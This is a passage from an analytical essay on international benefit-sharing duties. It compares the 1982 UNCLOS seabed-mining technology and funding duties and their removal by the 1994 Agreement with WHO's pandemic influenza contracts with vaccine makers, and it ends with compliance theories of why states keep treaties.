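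The technology duty could be mild or drastic depending on what "fair and reasonable" meant, and Stoll describes two possible readings. If it meant a market price, Article 5 resembled the antitrust and patent rules that many market economies already apply to owners who abuse a dominant position. If fairness also included developing states' interest in taking part, the price would be below the market price. Few owners would sell voluntarily at that price, so the Enterprise could nearly always turn to the contractors, who would in effect subsidize it. Article 5 did not settle which reading applied, so the duty was least precise on the point that mattered most to a company. An arbitrator could have decided the question, but only after the company had signed the contract.

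Stoll also notes that Article 5 went beyond ordinary competition law. Antitrust authorities act against the company that abuses its position, but Article 5 required a mining contractor to step in when the rest of the industry refused to sell on fair terms, even if the contractor had done nothing wrong.

### How the Boat Paper became the 1994 Agreement

By 1990 UNCLOS had nearly reached the 60 ratifications it needed to enter into force, but hardly any were from industrial states. Developing states faced the prospect of an Enterprise with a legal right to money and technology whose holders had not joined the treaty. In July 1990 the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, began informal consultations to bring the industrial states into the treaty.

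About 30 states took part at first and spent two years identifying the obstacles. They settled on nine subjects: costs to the parties, the Enterprise, decision-making, the review conference, technology transfer, production limits, compensation for mining countries on land, financial terms, and the environment. Many of these had been on the Reagan administration's list in 1981. From 1992 the talks were open to everyone, and up to 90 delegations came. The talks took fifteen rounds in all. Nobody kept official records, so delegates could explore a compromise without committing their governments to it.

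In August 1993, individuals from eleven countries circulated an unsigned draft, nicknamed the "Boat Paper" after the picture on its cover. Six were developing countries (Brazil, Fiji, Indonesia, Jamaica, Kenya and Nigeria), and the others were Australia, Britain, Germany, Italy and the United States. The paper did not necessarily reflect any delegation's position, which probably made it easier for diplomats from developing countries to help draft concessions that their governments had resisted for a decade.

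The Boat Paper also helped settle what form the changes should take. In April 1993 the options had included a protocol amending UNCLOS, an agreed interpretation, and a temporary regime with a new conference later. The Boat Paper returned to an earlier idea, an agreement on "implementing" Part XI. Such an agreement allowed states to set aside clauses they disliked without using the treaty's amendment procedure.

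The Netherlands and Sierra Leone submitted their own papers, and six investors with early claims to seabed sites, including China, France, India and Japan, proposed amendments. But the Boat Paper quickly became the text everyone worked from. Its drafters revised it in November 1993, and by February 1994 it had become a draft agreement. The General Assembly adopted the final version on 28 July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions.

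### The 1994 Agreement, clause by clause

The *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994; full text from the Centre for International Law) requires states to read it and Part XI as a single instrument, and it prevails where the two conflict. Any state that has joined UNCLOS since the Agreement was adopted has automatically accepted it too, and so cannot choose the 1982 version.

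**Technology.** One sentence removed the duty to license: "The provisions of Annex III, article 5, of the Convention shall not apply." The Enterprise and developing states must now look for technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If they cannot get it, the Authority "may request" contractors and their sponsoring states to cooperate in "facilitating" its acquisition on fair commercial terms, consistent with the protection of intellectual property. Article IV of the NPT also uses the verb "facilitate." A contractor's duty of result thus became a duty of effort that arises only if the Authority makes a request. Developing states gained something, because the new clause names them alongside the Enterprise and has no time limit.

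The Enterprise must conduct its first mining operations through joint ventures. Stoll warns that this may transfer no technology, since the partner can run all the machinery without disclosing its designs. Oil companies' joint ventures often include duties to share information and train the other partner's staff, and the Enterprise would have to negotiate similar terms.

**Funding.** The parties no longer have a duty to pay for the Enterprise's first mine, and they have no obligation to finance any later mine or joint venture.

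The Authority's secretariat performs the Enterprise's functions, mainly studying markets and assessing data, under an interim director general. The Authority's Council must consider making the Enterprise independent when someone applies for a joint venture with the Enterprise or when another operator gets approval to mine. The Council must grant independence if joint ventures would accord with "sound commercial principles". The Enterprise has the same obligations as any other contractor.

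**Reserved areas** survived, but the company that gave up a site now has the first right to enter a joint venture with the Enterprise there. If the Enterprise does not apply to work the site within 15 years, the company may apply for it, provided it offers in good faith to include the Enterprise as a partner. The 15 years start when the Enterprise becomes independent or when the site is reserved, whichever is later. The Enterprise is still not independent, so the period has not started for any site.

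**Control.** The Council has 36 members, in groups that vote as chambers. One chamber consists of four states chosen from the eight that have invested most in seabed mining. A substantive decision fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it, so three of those four states can block any such decision, including one to make the Enterprise independent. But a mining application recommended by the Authority's technical commission passes unless two-thirds of the Council, including a majority in every chamber, votes against it.

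In 1982 negotiators agreed on specific payment rates for mining contractors, including an option to pay 5% of the metals' market value for the first ten years of production and 12% after that. The 1994 Agreement replaced these with the principle that rates should be within the range for similar mining on land. It also ended the limits on seabed production that had protected developing countries with mines on land. Those countries may now receive help from a fund, but its only sources are voluntary contributions and whatever remains of contractors' payments after the Authority has covered its costs.

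In return, non-holders got a treaty that most of the holders were willing to join. They insisted on some assurance of this: the 1994 Agreement could enter into force only if at least seven states with early mining investments, five of them developed, accepted it. It entered into force in 1996. Non-holders also kept the common heritage principle, the Authority's role as licensor, the reserved areas with their survey data, and contractors' duty to train people from developing countries. Nearly all industrial states now help pay for the Authority. It had 172 members in March 2026, of which 155 had joined the 1994 Agreement (International Seabed Authority, 2026). The other 17, including Egypt and Sudan, joined UNCLOS before the changes and never formally accepted them, but they take part in the Authority's work under the new terms.

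### The six questions answered for 1982 and 1994

| Question | 1982 text | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty? | Contractors owe technology, with a fallback duty on states. All parties owe funding. | Contractors and states must cooperate on technology. Nobody owes funding. |
| What must they deliver? | A licence with equipment, manuals and training at a fair commercial price, and loans and guarantees for one mine | Help in acquiring technology on commercial terms |
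| What triggers the duty? | The Enterprise cannot buy equivalent technology, and the Authority makes a request. Funding starts when UNCLOS enters into force. | The Enterprise or a developing state cannot obtain technology, and the Authority chooses to make a request. |
| Who may claim? | The Authority and the Enterprise, and developing states in limited cases | Mainly the Authority. States may challenge how it acts. |
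| What forum and remedy? | Compulsory settlement under Part XI, arbitration on price, then fines or loss of the contract | The Seabed Disputes Chamber, which cannot review the Authority's discretion |
| How can a holder get out? | Stay out of UNCLOS or leave on a year's notice | The same, or cooperate without result |

Stoll's analysis explains the weak entries for claimant and forum in 1994. He concludes that the Enterprise could not sue the Authority for failing to ask contractors for help, because it has no contractual right to the technology. A member state could bring a case, but "may request" makes the decision discretionary, and the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, has power over such decisions only if the Authority exceeds or misuses its powers. The entry for reserved areas would be the same in both columns, because contractors still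 have to hand over a site and its data.

### The Enterprise and the reserved areas in 2026

The Enterprise has not yet mined anything. In May 2026 it consisted of an interim director general and one research assistant, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Report on activities related to the Enterprise* (2026). They follow metal markets, comment on draft mining rules and look for a partner.

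The Canadian company Nautilus Minerals proposed a joint venture with the Enterprise in 2012, but the Council considered it too early to make the Enterprise independent. Poland expressed interest in 2018, but no joint venture followed. The interim director general presented a draft joint-venture agreement at a contractors' meeting in Goa in September 2025, and describes the latest talks with one potential partner as "very encouraging". The partner would supply capital and technology, and the Enterprise would contribute reserved areas. Some potential partners are reluctant because the Authority has not adopted rules for commercial mining. Neither UNCLOS nor the 1994 Agreement defines "sound commercial principles", so a partner cannot be sure what the Council would approve.

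Private companies have made more use of the reserved areas. In 2008 Nauru and Tonga sponsored applications from two local companies with foreign backing, NORI and TOML, which received exploration contracts in 2011 and 2012. Both are now subsidiaries of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). Companies sponsored by Kiribati, Singapore and the Cook Islands later obtained reserved areas.

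This was possible because the Authority has in practice treated a state as having "effective control" of any company it registers and regulates, even if foreigners own the shares. A mining firm gains a site that another company has already surveyed, and does not have to find a second site to give away. The sponsoring state can expect fees, training and perhaps royalties, but it must supervise the miner, a duty that the Tribunal's 2011 advisory opinion applies equally to rich and poor sponsors. The drafters of 1982 intended developing states to become mining operators, but this arrangement mostly makes them sponsors of someone else's operation.

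Impossible Metals Bahrain, an affiliate of an American start-up, submitted another application in September 2025. Bahrain is one of the 17 members of the Authority that have not joined the 1994 Agreement. One day after the application, the interim director general told the Authority that the Enterprise had no objection. The Enterprise had two staff and no capital, so it could hardly have claimed the site for itself, but each area it gives up leaves it with less to offer a partner.

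The Enterprise may also lose sites to miners outside the UNCLOS system. The interim director general reports that applications made outside the system overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres of reserved areas, roughly the size of Austria. *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) reports that the United States has begun to license nodule mining under its own law. The Metals Company's use of this route prompted an inquiry by the Authority. NORI and TOML are contesting the inquiry in what *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) calls the Seabed Disputes Chamber's first contentious proceedings.

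No one has received any revenue from seabed mining. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts (Center for Biological Diversity, *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium*, 2026), but commercial mining has not begun (Eco-Business, *Deep-sea mining rules stall despite mounting urgency*). The Authority's $26.4 million budget for 2025–2026 still relies on members' contributions. Its secretariat has written a concept note for a Common Heritage Fund, one possible way to distribute future revenue. Members are still negotiating how to share the benefits, along with the rest of the mining rules, and the talks will continue into 2027 (RIFS, *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?*, 2026).

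The delay in writing the seabed mining rules shows that a deadline alone does not ensure that an obligation is met. Under the 1994 Agreement, the Council must complete the rules within two years if a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract requests them. Nauru made such a request in 2021, and the Council missed the 2023 deadline. The only consequence is that the Council must consider a pending application even without finished rules, which helps the applicant but not the states waiting for revenue. More than 40 governments now oppose mining until more is known about its environmental risks. They include intended beneficiaries, such as Brazil and Mexico, that would rather wait for their share of the revenue.

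Reserved areas are the part of the 1982 design that has worked best. Companies have repeatedly handed over sites and survey data because they cannot otherwise get a contract for their own half. Since they must deliver first, nobody has to sue them for delivery. The technology and funding duties, by contrast, would have required holders to perform years after they got their contracts. Even the reserved-area duty has become weaker for newer kinds of deposit, where an applicant may offer the Enterprise a stake in a future joint venture instead of a site.

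### Why the exact duties disappeared

One reading of 1994 is that the exact duties drove the holders away. The timing supports this. The United States refused to sign in 1982, when mining still looked promising and the Cold War was far from over, so neither falling prices nor better relations with Moscow can explain its decision. The other six industrial states that had refused to join on the 1982 terms all did so by the end of 1998, after the 1994 Agreement had removed the duties. (Russia took the Soviet Union's place.)

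But the holders objected to more than the duties to share benefits. The nine subjects in the consultations also included voting, amendments and production limits, which concern control over mining. The 1994 Agreement changed these at the same time as technology and funding, so it is impossible to tell how many holders would have accepted Article 5 if they had been given a veto. France, Japan and the Soviet Union signed UNCLOS with Article 5 in it, which secured them early claims to mining sites. But none of them ratified it until after 1994, so their signatures are weak evidence that they would have carried out the duty.

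The other reading is that circumstances changed. When Pérez de Cuéllar opened the talks in 1990, he pointed out that commercial mining was no longer expected until the next century and that international tension had given way to cooperation. Private investment in seabed mining had almost stopped. Members of the Group of 77, the developing states' main negotiating bloc, increasingly accepted that the seabed would yield much less than they had hoped. Stoll adds that the technology had become easier to buy, and that the campaign for a New International Economic Order had failed while intellectual property rights were growing stronger. These changes explain why developing states were willing to give up in 1994 what they had insisted on in 1982, a share of profits that nobody now expected soon.

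The two readings are compatible, since the terms of Part XI explain why holders stayed out and the poor market helps explain why non-holders conceded. Higher metal prices would have made Article 5 more valuable to developing states, but would also have given holders more reason to mine without joining UNCLOS. The United States had passed a law to allow such mining in 1980, and several other industrial states had followed. The recent rise in metal prices is a partial test. Copper averaged $13,012 a tonne in January 2026, 46% more than a year earlier, and the United States is now licensing mining outside the Authority even though the duties that Reagan rejected are gone.

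No company ever operated under the technology duty in Article 5, because UNCLOS entered into force on 16 November 1994, the same day that states began to apply the 1994 Agreement provisionally. The seabed record is therefore good evidence about whether holders will accept exact duties in advance, but not about whether they would have honoured them. The concessions did not win over the United States, the holder that had objected most loudly. It signed the 1994 Agreement, but its Senate has never approved either the Agreement or UNCLOS.

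## The case for contracts with companies: the pandemic influenza agreements

In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the laboratory network that WHO coordinates. More people had died of H5N1 in Indonesia than in any other country, so vaccine developers particularly wanted its viruses. For decades countries had given the network flu samples for free, and the network had passed them to vaccine makers without asking for anything in return. Indonesia objected after learning that CSL, an Australian company, had used an Indonesian virus to develop a vaccine. In a pandemic, rich countries would probably buy up such a vaccine, and Indonesia would have to wait or go without.

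Indonesia claimed its viruses as sovereign property and denied any duty to share them. The International Health Regulations, WHO's binding rules on outbreaks, left some room for this position because they require states to report dangerous outbreaks but do not expressly require them to share samples. Other governments objected that withholding samples endangered everyone, including Indonesians, because laboratories could no longer track how the virus was changing. Indonesia also pursued a private deal with the American company Baxter, offering samples in exchange for help with making vaccines.

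WHO's member states began negotiating in May 2007. According to *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* (2010), developing countries wanted binding terms in the contract for sharing samples, while developed countries wanted no binding obligation to provide vaccines, possibly in part because they feared losing the ability to order vaccine in advance. In 2009, before the negotiators had agreed, H1N1 swine flu spread around the world. Affected countries shared their samples without demanding anything in return, and rich countries got more vaccine and got it sooner. WHO sent 78 million doses to poorer countries, many of which donors no longer needed.

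The two sides still disagreed about the contract, the benefits and intellectual property when 74 states met during the pandemic in October 2009, as WHO reported in April 2010. A new working group reached a compromise in April 2011, and the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, adopted it in May as the PIP Framework.

### A resolution that binds no company and a contract that does

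The World Health Assembly adopted WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2011) under Article 23 of the WHO Constitution, which covers recommendations, so much of the text is advice to governments. Member states "should urge" vaccine makers to set aside part of each production cycle for developing countries, charge poorer countries less and transfer technology, but a company that does none of these things breaks no rule.

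The promise to set aside vaccine appears again in an annex, the SMTA2, this time as a company's contractual commitment to WHO. Once the company signs, the promise no longer depends on the legal status of the resolution. *A roadmap to equity in pandemic preparedness, prevention and response* reports that scholars have praised this way of getting binding contracts out of a non-binding framework.

Companies have a reason to sign an SMTA2 because they need the virus. A separate agreement, SMTA1, governs transfers within WHO's network, and laboratories accept it when they take up their WHO designation. Under SMTA1, they may send pandemic flu viruses outside the network only to recipients that have signed an SMTA2. A laboratory that seriously breaks the rules can lose its designation. WHO can therefore control companies' access through public laboratories that it already supervises, without waiting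 for governments to pass laws.

In practice the control is looser. WHO records each transfer in a public online register, and each shipment carries a notice that the recipient must sign an SMTA2 in exchange for using the material. This suggests a company can have the virus before it signs. A seabed miner, by contrast, must offer a reserved area before it gets its contract. The Framework also allows a state to supply viruses directly to a company, provided the state gives WHO's network the same material on a priority basis.

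### What a company signs

Anyone outside the network who receives pandemic flu material must sign an SMTA2, including universities and biotechnology firms. The original wording covered only those who "receive" the material, so a manufacturer could avoid signing by paying a contractor to work with the virus. In May 2019 the Assembly amended a footnote to close this gap, and certain indirect uses now also require an SMTA2, as the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2022) records. The amendment does not cover genetic sequence data, which *Navigating the policy landscape* notes are outside the definition of the material.

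A signatory's obligations depend on what it makes. A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two of six options. Knowledge Ecology International, an American group that campaigns on patents and access to medicines, compared these options with the 14 vaccine contracts that WHO had published by February 2023. The table is based on the group's *Article 10. WHO Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing System* (2023).

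| Option | What the company promises | Contracts with vaccine makers that include it |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Donate at least 10% of real-time vaccine production to WHO | 14 |
| A2 | Reserve at least 10% of real-time production for WHO at affordable prices | 14 |
| A3 | Donate an agreed number of antiviral treatment courses | 0 |
| A4 | Reserve an agreed number of antiviral courses at affordable prices | 0 |
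| A5 | License its technology to makers in developing countries on fair terms, with affordable royalties | 0 |
| A6 | License it royalty-free to those makers or to WHO | 0 |

The counts for the first two options overstate the companies' commitments, because the companies promised less than the amounts on the menu. A company that accepted both options as written would owe WHO 20% of its output. But a footnote allows "flexibility" in a range of 5–20%, and 12 of the 14 contracts commit the company to only 10% in total. Nine of those split it into 8% donated and 2% reserved. All but two of the contracts reserve less than 5%, which is below the range if the range applies to each option separately. WHO has evidently accepted 10% as a total for both.

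The model contract does not define "affordable prices", so the term has the same weakness as "fair and reasonable" in the 1982 seabed text. The donated share is more precise, and it is a duty of result because WHO can compare the doses it receives with the factory's output. WHO also sets the delivery timetable, in consultation with an advisory group and in coordination with the company.

Makers of other products, such as test kits, need to choose only one option, which may be training or support for laboratories. Universities and research institutes "shall consider contributing" from a list of possible benefits, so an institute could consider the list, give nothing and still comply. Knowledge Ecology International found the same wording in every agreement with these institutions that it reviewed.

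### Disputes and breach

If WHO and a company cannot settle a dispute by negotiation or other non-binding means, it goes to binding arbitration "on conditions that are mutually agreed by the parties". This clause is stronger than anything in Article IV of the NPT. Courts in most countries will enforce an arbitrator's award against a company's assets under a 1958 convention. But the model contract does not name an arbitral institution, a place or a time limit. If a signed contract also omitted them, a company could delay the case by disputing the procedure.

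The model likewise leaves the parties to agree on liability, warranties, termination, force majeure and the governing law. It sets no penalty for delivering late or not at all. Each company negotiates these points separately, so one contract may be much easier to enforce than another. Force majeure matters most, because a pandemic is the kind of event that companies cite when they cannot perform.

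Suppose a vaccine maker in Norland has promised WHO 8% of its output and delivers nothing for the first three months of a pandemic. WHO could start arbitration, but a commercial case often takes more than a year. By then much of the population may have been infected, and money would not replace the missing doses. An interim order to deliver would help more, if the arbitration rules in the contract allow one and the company obeys it.

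WHO's other possible sanction is to stop supplying the company with viruses. The Framework provides for suspending laboratories that breach the rules, but has no equivalent for manufacturers. Even if a contract allowed it, cutting off a vaccine maker during a pandemic would reduce the world's supply of vaccine, including for the countries WHO was trying to help. The threat is more believable between pandemics, but the company owes very little then.

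Terms can also change through renegotiation. WHO and each manufacturer review their contract at least every four years, and a new agreement replaces the old one. The changes do not always favour the company. GSK, one of the largest vaccine makers, first promised to donate 7.5% and reserve 2.5%, but its 2022 contract raised the donation to 8% and lowered the reserved share to 2%, which are the usual terms.

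### The Seqirus contract

The flu vaccine business of CSL, the company at the centre of Indonesia's complaint, is now part of Seqirus. In March 2017, Seqirus signed an SMTA2 in which it promised to donate 10% of its real-time pandemic vaccine production to WHO and reserve another 2.5% at affordable prices. This is the largest donated share among the 14 contracts, though Sanofi promised a larger total share by donating 7.5% and reserving 7.5%.

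If Seqirus made 40 million doses in the first month of production, it would owe WHO 4 million free doses and would have to hold another million for WHO to buy. If a contaminated batch cut output to 20 million, both amounts would halve. The company would not have broken its promise, and WHO's supply would fall in the same proportion as its customers' supply. If output rose, both amounts would rise without new negotiation.

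WHO's share is due while the company is still filling paying governments' orders, unlike a donation of surplus stock. CSL Seqirus (2026) publicly repeated its main commitment in May 2026, confirming that developing countries would receive 10% of its output in real time if an influenza pandemic were declared.

The announcement was about a different contract, which reserves a share of the company's output for Latin America and the Caribbean. CSL Seqirus also has more than 30 partnerships with governments, so WHO's share will compete with other purchase contracts.

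### The Partnership Contribution

The companies also pay money every year, whether or not there is a pandemic. Under the Framework, makers of flu vaccines, diagnostics and drugs that use WHO's network "will make" an annual Partnership Contribution. Together their payments are to equal half the network's running costs. Those costs were about $56.5 million in 2010, so the companies' half came to roughly $28 million a year, starting in 2012.

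WHO and its advisory group divide the total according to each company's sales of flu products. In one early allocation, GSK, Sanofi and Roche each owed about $6.2 million, together nearly two-thirds of the target, while many of the smallest firms owed $2,799 each. The amounts depend mainly on seasonal vaccine sales, because that is what most of these companies sell in a normal year.

No contract obliges a company to pay the contribution. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* (2025) describes it as not obligatory but adds that most manufacturers do pay. WHO has collected more than $350 million, which is nearly 90% of the roughly $395 million that would have been due from 2012 to 2025 if the annual target had stayed at about $28 million. This is a good record, given that WHO cannot use arbitration to enforce payment.

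The companies probably pay largely because they depend on WHO's laboratory network, which handles over 12 million samples a year. Seasonal flu viruses change constantly, and vaccine makers rely on the network to recommend which strains to use. For a large company, a few million dollars is a modest price for keeping this service running. The companies do complain that WHO takes too little account of their comments on how it spends the money.

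WHO spends part of the money on preparing countries for a pandemic and keeps part for responding to one. *Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response* (Rawlings, Kim and Huvos, 2026) reports that WHO has supported work in 86 countries, helping 37 of them update their pandemic plans and 16 reach its standard for a stable, well-functioning medicines regulator. Having such a regulator can matter as much as the vaccine itself, since a country cannot use donated doses until its regulator has approved them.

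The same work was of some use in the COVID-19 pandemic. Of 48 countries that had received help with regulation, 47 licensed at least one COVID-19 vaccine. Eight countries that had received no vaccine in 2009 licensed one within 15 days of WHO's emergency approval. These results are encouraging, but Rawlings and colleagues work for WHO and do not compare the countries with similar ones that received no help. Many regulators would have moved quickly in 2021 anyway.

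### What WHO has secured

WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that WHO has signed more than 100 SMTA2s and secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production. The number of contracts overstates the system's size. An earlier WHO count included 76 contracts with academic and research institutions, of which 29 had offered a contribution, usually training. One offer led to a workshop with the University of Siena for 13 laboratory staff from 12 countries. At the beginning of 2026, only 19 contracts were with makers of pandemic products, according to WHO's *Six years after COVID-19's global alarm* (2026).

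The 11% comes from 17 vaccine makers, which Rawlings and colleagues estimate would produce 87% of the world's pandemic flu vaccine. Based on the latest estimate of capacity, WHO would get at best about 940 million doses over the first 12 months of production, which implies a world output of roughly 8.5 billion. WHO's share would average 78 million doses a month, as many as it distributed during the entire 2009 pandemic.

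About 4 billion people live in low-income and lower-middle-income countries. If WHO sent all 940 million doses there, 24% of them could get one dose each. People with no immunity to a new flu virus may well need two doses, in which case the supply would cover 470 million people, or 12%. Rawlings and colleagues report that after a year of COVID-19 vaccines, only 4% of people in low-income countries were fully vaccinated, compared with 70% in high-income countries. The contracts would therefore let poorer countries protect health workers and many of the people at highest risk, but most of the population would still depend on other supplies.

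The best-case estimate may also be very inaccurate. *Pandemic Influenza Vaccines* points out that capacity estimates describe a full year's output, and that full-scale production starts only when a suitable strain is ready. Its figure of 6.4 billion doses for 2019 assumes that each person needs a single dose with 15 micrograms of the active ingredient. The first H5N1 vaccine licensed in the United States, in 2007, needed two injections of 90 micrograms, or 12 times as much per person. Later vaccines need much less because they contain additives called adjuvants, but nobody knows in advance what the next virus will require.

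WHO would also have to buy some of these doses. In the 14 contracts published by 2023, donations made up an average of about three-quarters of the promised shares, unweighted by company size. At that ratio, around 700 million of the 940 million doses would be free, and someone would have to fund the other 240 million.

Supplies of other products are small compared with these numbers. WHO lists 250,000 diagnostic kits, the same number that one company, Quidel, agreed to reserve in 2016. By 2023 the only syringe contract was for 25 million syringes, enough for less than 3% of the vaccine doses. WHO also reports up to 5 million courses of antiviral treatment.

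### The advantages of binding the company

A contract puts the duty on the company that owns the factory, whereas Article IV of the NPT imposes no obligations on companies. The company that owes the doses also decides where each batch goes and holds the production records that an arbitrator would need, although WHO would first have to obtain them.

Parliaments do not have to ratify contracts. UNCLOS took 12 years to enter into force, but an SMTA2 can take effect when WHO and the company sign it. A dispute between WHO and the company's home government does not end the contract. The United States left WHO in January 2026, and that alone does not release an American manufacturer from its contract.

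However, the need for signatures also causes delays, because WHO has to negotiate with each company and the Framework sets no deadline. About six years after the Framework was adopted, only nine vaccine makers had a contract, although 18 active makers were using the network. Most of the contracts WHO had published by 2023 dated from 2016 or later. If a pandemic had begun in 2012, WHO could have claimed very little. It has since sped up, signing eight new agreements with manufacturers in 2025.

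Contracts can also be tailored to each company. The 1982 seabed rules imposed the same technology duty on every miner, and the main industrial states stayed out. The influenza negotiators instead let companies choose from a menu of commitments and a range of percentages, and most of the industry eventually signed. This flexibility also allowed companies to commit to low percentages. Supporters had expected WHO to get better terms as a single negotiator than poor countries could get one by one, but *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* reports doubts about WHO's bargaining power. WHO is one of many customers seeking vaccine from a few manufacturers.

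Percentages also work better than fixed quantities when a technology is changing. Nobody in 2011 could have known how much vaccine the industry would be able to make in 2026. Because WHO's claim was a percentage, it grew with production capacity, and no one had to renegotiate the Framework.

### The limits

No influenza pandemic has occurred since the Framework began, so no vaccine maker has yet had to deliver the doses it promised. *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos* calls the Framework the "first and only functioning" global system of its kind for public health. This is a fair description of the exchange of viruses, the annual payments and the signing of contracts, but for vaccine delivery it is a prediction. So far the companies have a record of delivering only the annual contribution, which they are not contractually bound to pay. The influenza record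 therefore does not yet show whether a binding contract makes a holder deliver when delivery is costly.

Rawlings and colleagues confirm that the contracts are subject to national export rules, so a company's own government could also stop the doses at the border.

The menu has done little to spread the technology. No vaccine maker had chosen a licence by 2023, which is unsurprising because a licence would require the company to give something up immediately, while the alternative is a promise of doses that may never fall due. As with the seabed technology duty, holders have been willing to promise a share of what they produce but have resisted teaching others to produce it. A large buyer may have more success. PAHO, WHO's regional body for the Americas, could offer steady annual demand from a whole region. Under its supply agreement with CSL Seqirus, an Argentine firm will make part of the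 vaccine and CSL Seqirus is to facilitate the transfer of technology (PAHO, 2026).

The system also has leverage only over companies that need the virus. This is a problem for antivirals, because a firm can make a generic copy of an existing drug without a virus sample. In a statement to WHO's Executive Board, the industry federation IFPMA and two other trade groups complained that generic producers were signing SMTA2s voluntarily, while their own members had to sign to get pandemic viruses. They warned of a major gap in supply, since generic firms now make most of the world's antivirals. The complaint is partly self-interested, but the difference is real, because WHO has no virus to withhold from a generic producer and has to rely on persuasion.

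Knowledge Ecology International would separate benefit sharing from access to the virus altogether. It proposes a levy, initially 2% of sales, on pandemic products that sell more than $100 million in a year. The money would reward people and companies that openly share viruses, data, inventions or manufacturing know-how. The levy would apply even to firms that never ask WHO for a sample, but governments would have to agree to it and collect it, which brings back the difficulties of a treaty. *Equity in the pandemic treaty* goes further, arguing that trading access for benefits is fundamentally flawed and cannot achieve equity.

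Finally, the Framework covers only influenza viruses with pandemic potential, which excludes seasonal flu. WHO therefore had no contractual claim to COVID-19 vaccines, even from companies that had signed an SMTA2. Member states are negotiating a wider system in the PABS Annex.

### The six questions answered for influenza

| Question | SMTA2 with a vaccine maker | Partnership Contribution |
|---|---|---|
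| Who owes the duty? | The company that signed | Companies that use WHO's flu network, though no contract binds them |
| What must they deliver? | A fixed percentage of output, part free and part at an undefined "affordable" price | Half the network's running costs, divided by flu product sales |
| What triggers the duty? | Production of vaccine in a declared pandemic | The calendar year |
| Who may claim? | WHO | WHO can ask for payment but has no contract to sue on |
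| What forum and remedy? | Binding arbitration, with remedies that depend on the signed contract | None |
| How can a holder get out? | Obtain the virus elsewhere and never sign, renegotiate at a review, or use the contract's termination and force majeure terms | Stop paying |

Indonesia would still have no claim of its own, because the only parties to an SMTA2 are WHO and the recipient. A state that supplies the virus for a vaccine cannot take the manufacturer to arbitration. Indonesia would also have no fixed share of the doses. The Framework gives priority to developing countries, especially affected ones, according to public health risk and need, and WHO will settle the exact criteria only once a pandemic has begun. If a company failed to deliver, Indonesia would have to persuade WHO to bring the case.

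## The case that holders' interests decide, whatever the legal form

Vaccine makers promised WHO doses but no licences, and the main industrial states stayed out of the seabed treaty until the 1994 Agreement removed its duty to transfer technology. Sceptics infer from these choices that holders accept only the duties that suit them, keep to them only while they suit, and would have acted much the same without them. If so, better drafting will not get non-holders much more than holders already want to give.

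### The selection argument

By the 1990s, a group of scholars had found that states generally keep their treaties, even though hardly anyone punishes breaches. They blamed most breaches on unclear wording, weak administration and events outside a government's control, and recommended consultation and technical help over sanctions. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted that states generally comply but disputed the conclusion that enforcement hardly matters.

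They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and fifteen in a district that has not. She hears few wrong notes in either and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but an orchestra that seldom rehearses will choose easy pieces. Governments also choose what to attempt, and rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

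A fair comparison must account for a treaty's depth, which is how far it requires a state to depart from what it would have done anyway. Suppose Norland already sells Sudland forty fuel assemblies a year and signs a treaty promising at least thirty-five. Norland will comply perfectly, but Sudland will gain nothing unless Norland later wants to sell less. A promise of sixty assemblies would have a depth of twenty, and only Norland's record on those twenty would show whether the treaty worked.

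Downs and colleagues use a model of tariffs to explain why deeper treaties need more enforcement. Without a treaty, two countries each charge a 100% tariff, and a treaty would cut both tariffs by the same proportion. Each country gains from the other's cut but would gain more by keeping its own tariff high. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefit. The only deterrent is the other country's threat to raise its tariff again for long enough to wipe out the gain from cheating. In the model, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

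Both countries in this model can retaliate in kind. Non-holders usually cannot, so the enforcement problem in benefit-sharing is probably worse.

The history of arms control gives the argument some support. The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the numbers they already had or were building. SALT II, signed in 1979, left room for each side's nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. The great powers' Washington naval treaty of the 1920s was much more ambitious, and its parties cheated. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons each when the limit was 33,000. Trade rules fit the argument too. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also removed the losing party's power to veto a ruling.

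The treaties that ended the Cold War arms race are difficult for this theory to explain. START cut American and Soviet warheads by about 40% with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that these treaties may be shallower than they look, since the Soviet system that built the weapons was collapsing. This is plausible for START, signed in 1991, but less so for the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles. The reply also shows that the theory is hard to test. Nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty, so a sceptic can always argue that a treaty with a good record must have been shallow.

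In *The Limits of International Law Fifteen Years Later*, Goldsmith and Posner defend a broader theory from their 2005 book. They argue that states make and keep international law when it serves their interests, given the interests and power of other states. They left out any preference for obeying the law as such, to see how much they could explain without it. Their theory implies that a commitment may not survive a change in interests or relative power, and that states will often renegotiate a duty before they break it, which is roughly what happened with seabed mining. But they deny that law is unimportant, and think a treaty's terms matter "quite a lot" to whether cooperation succeeds.

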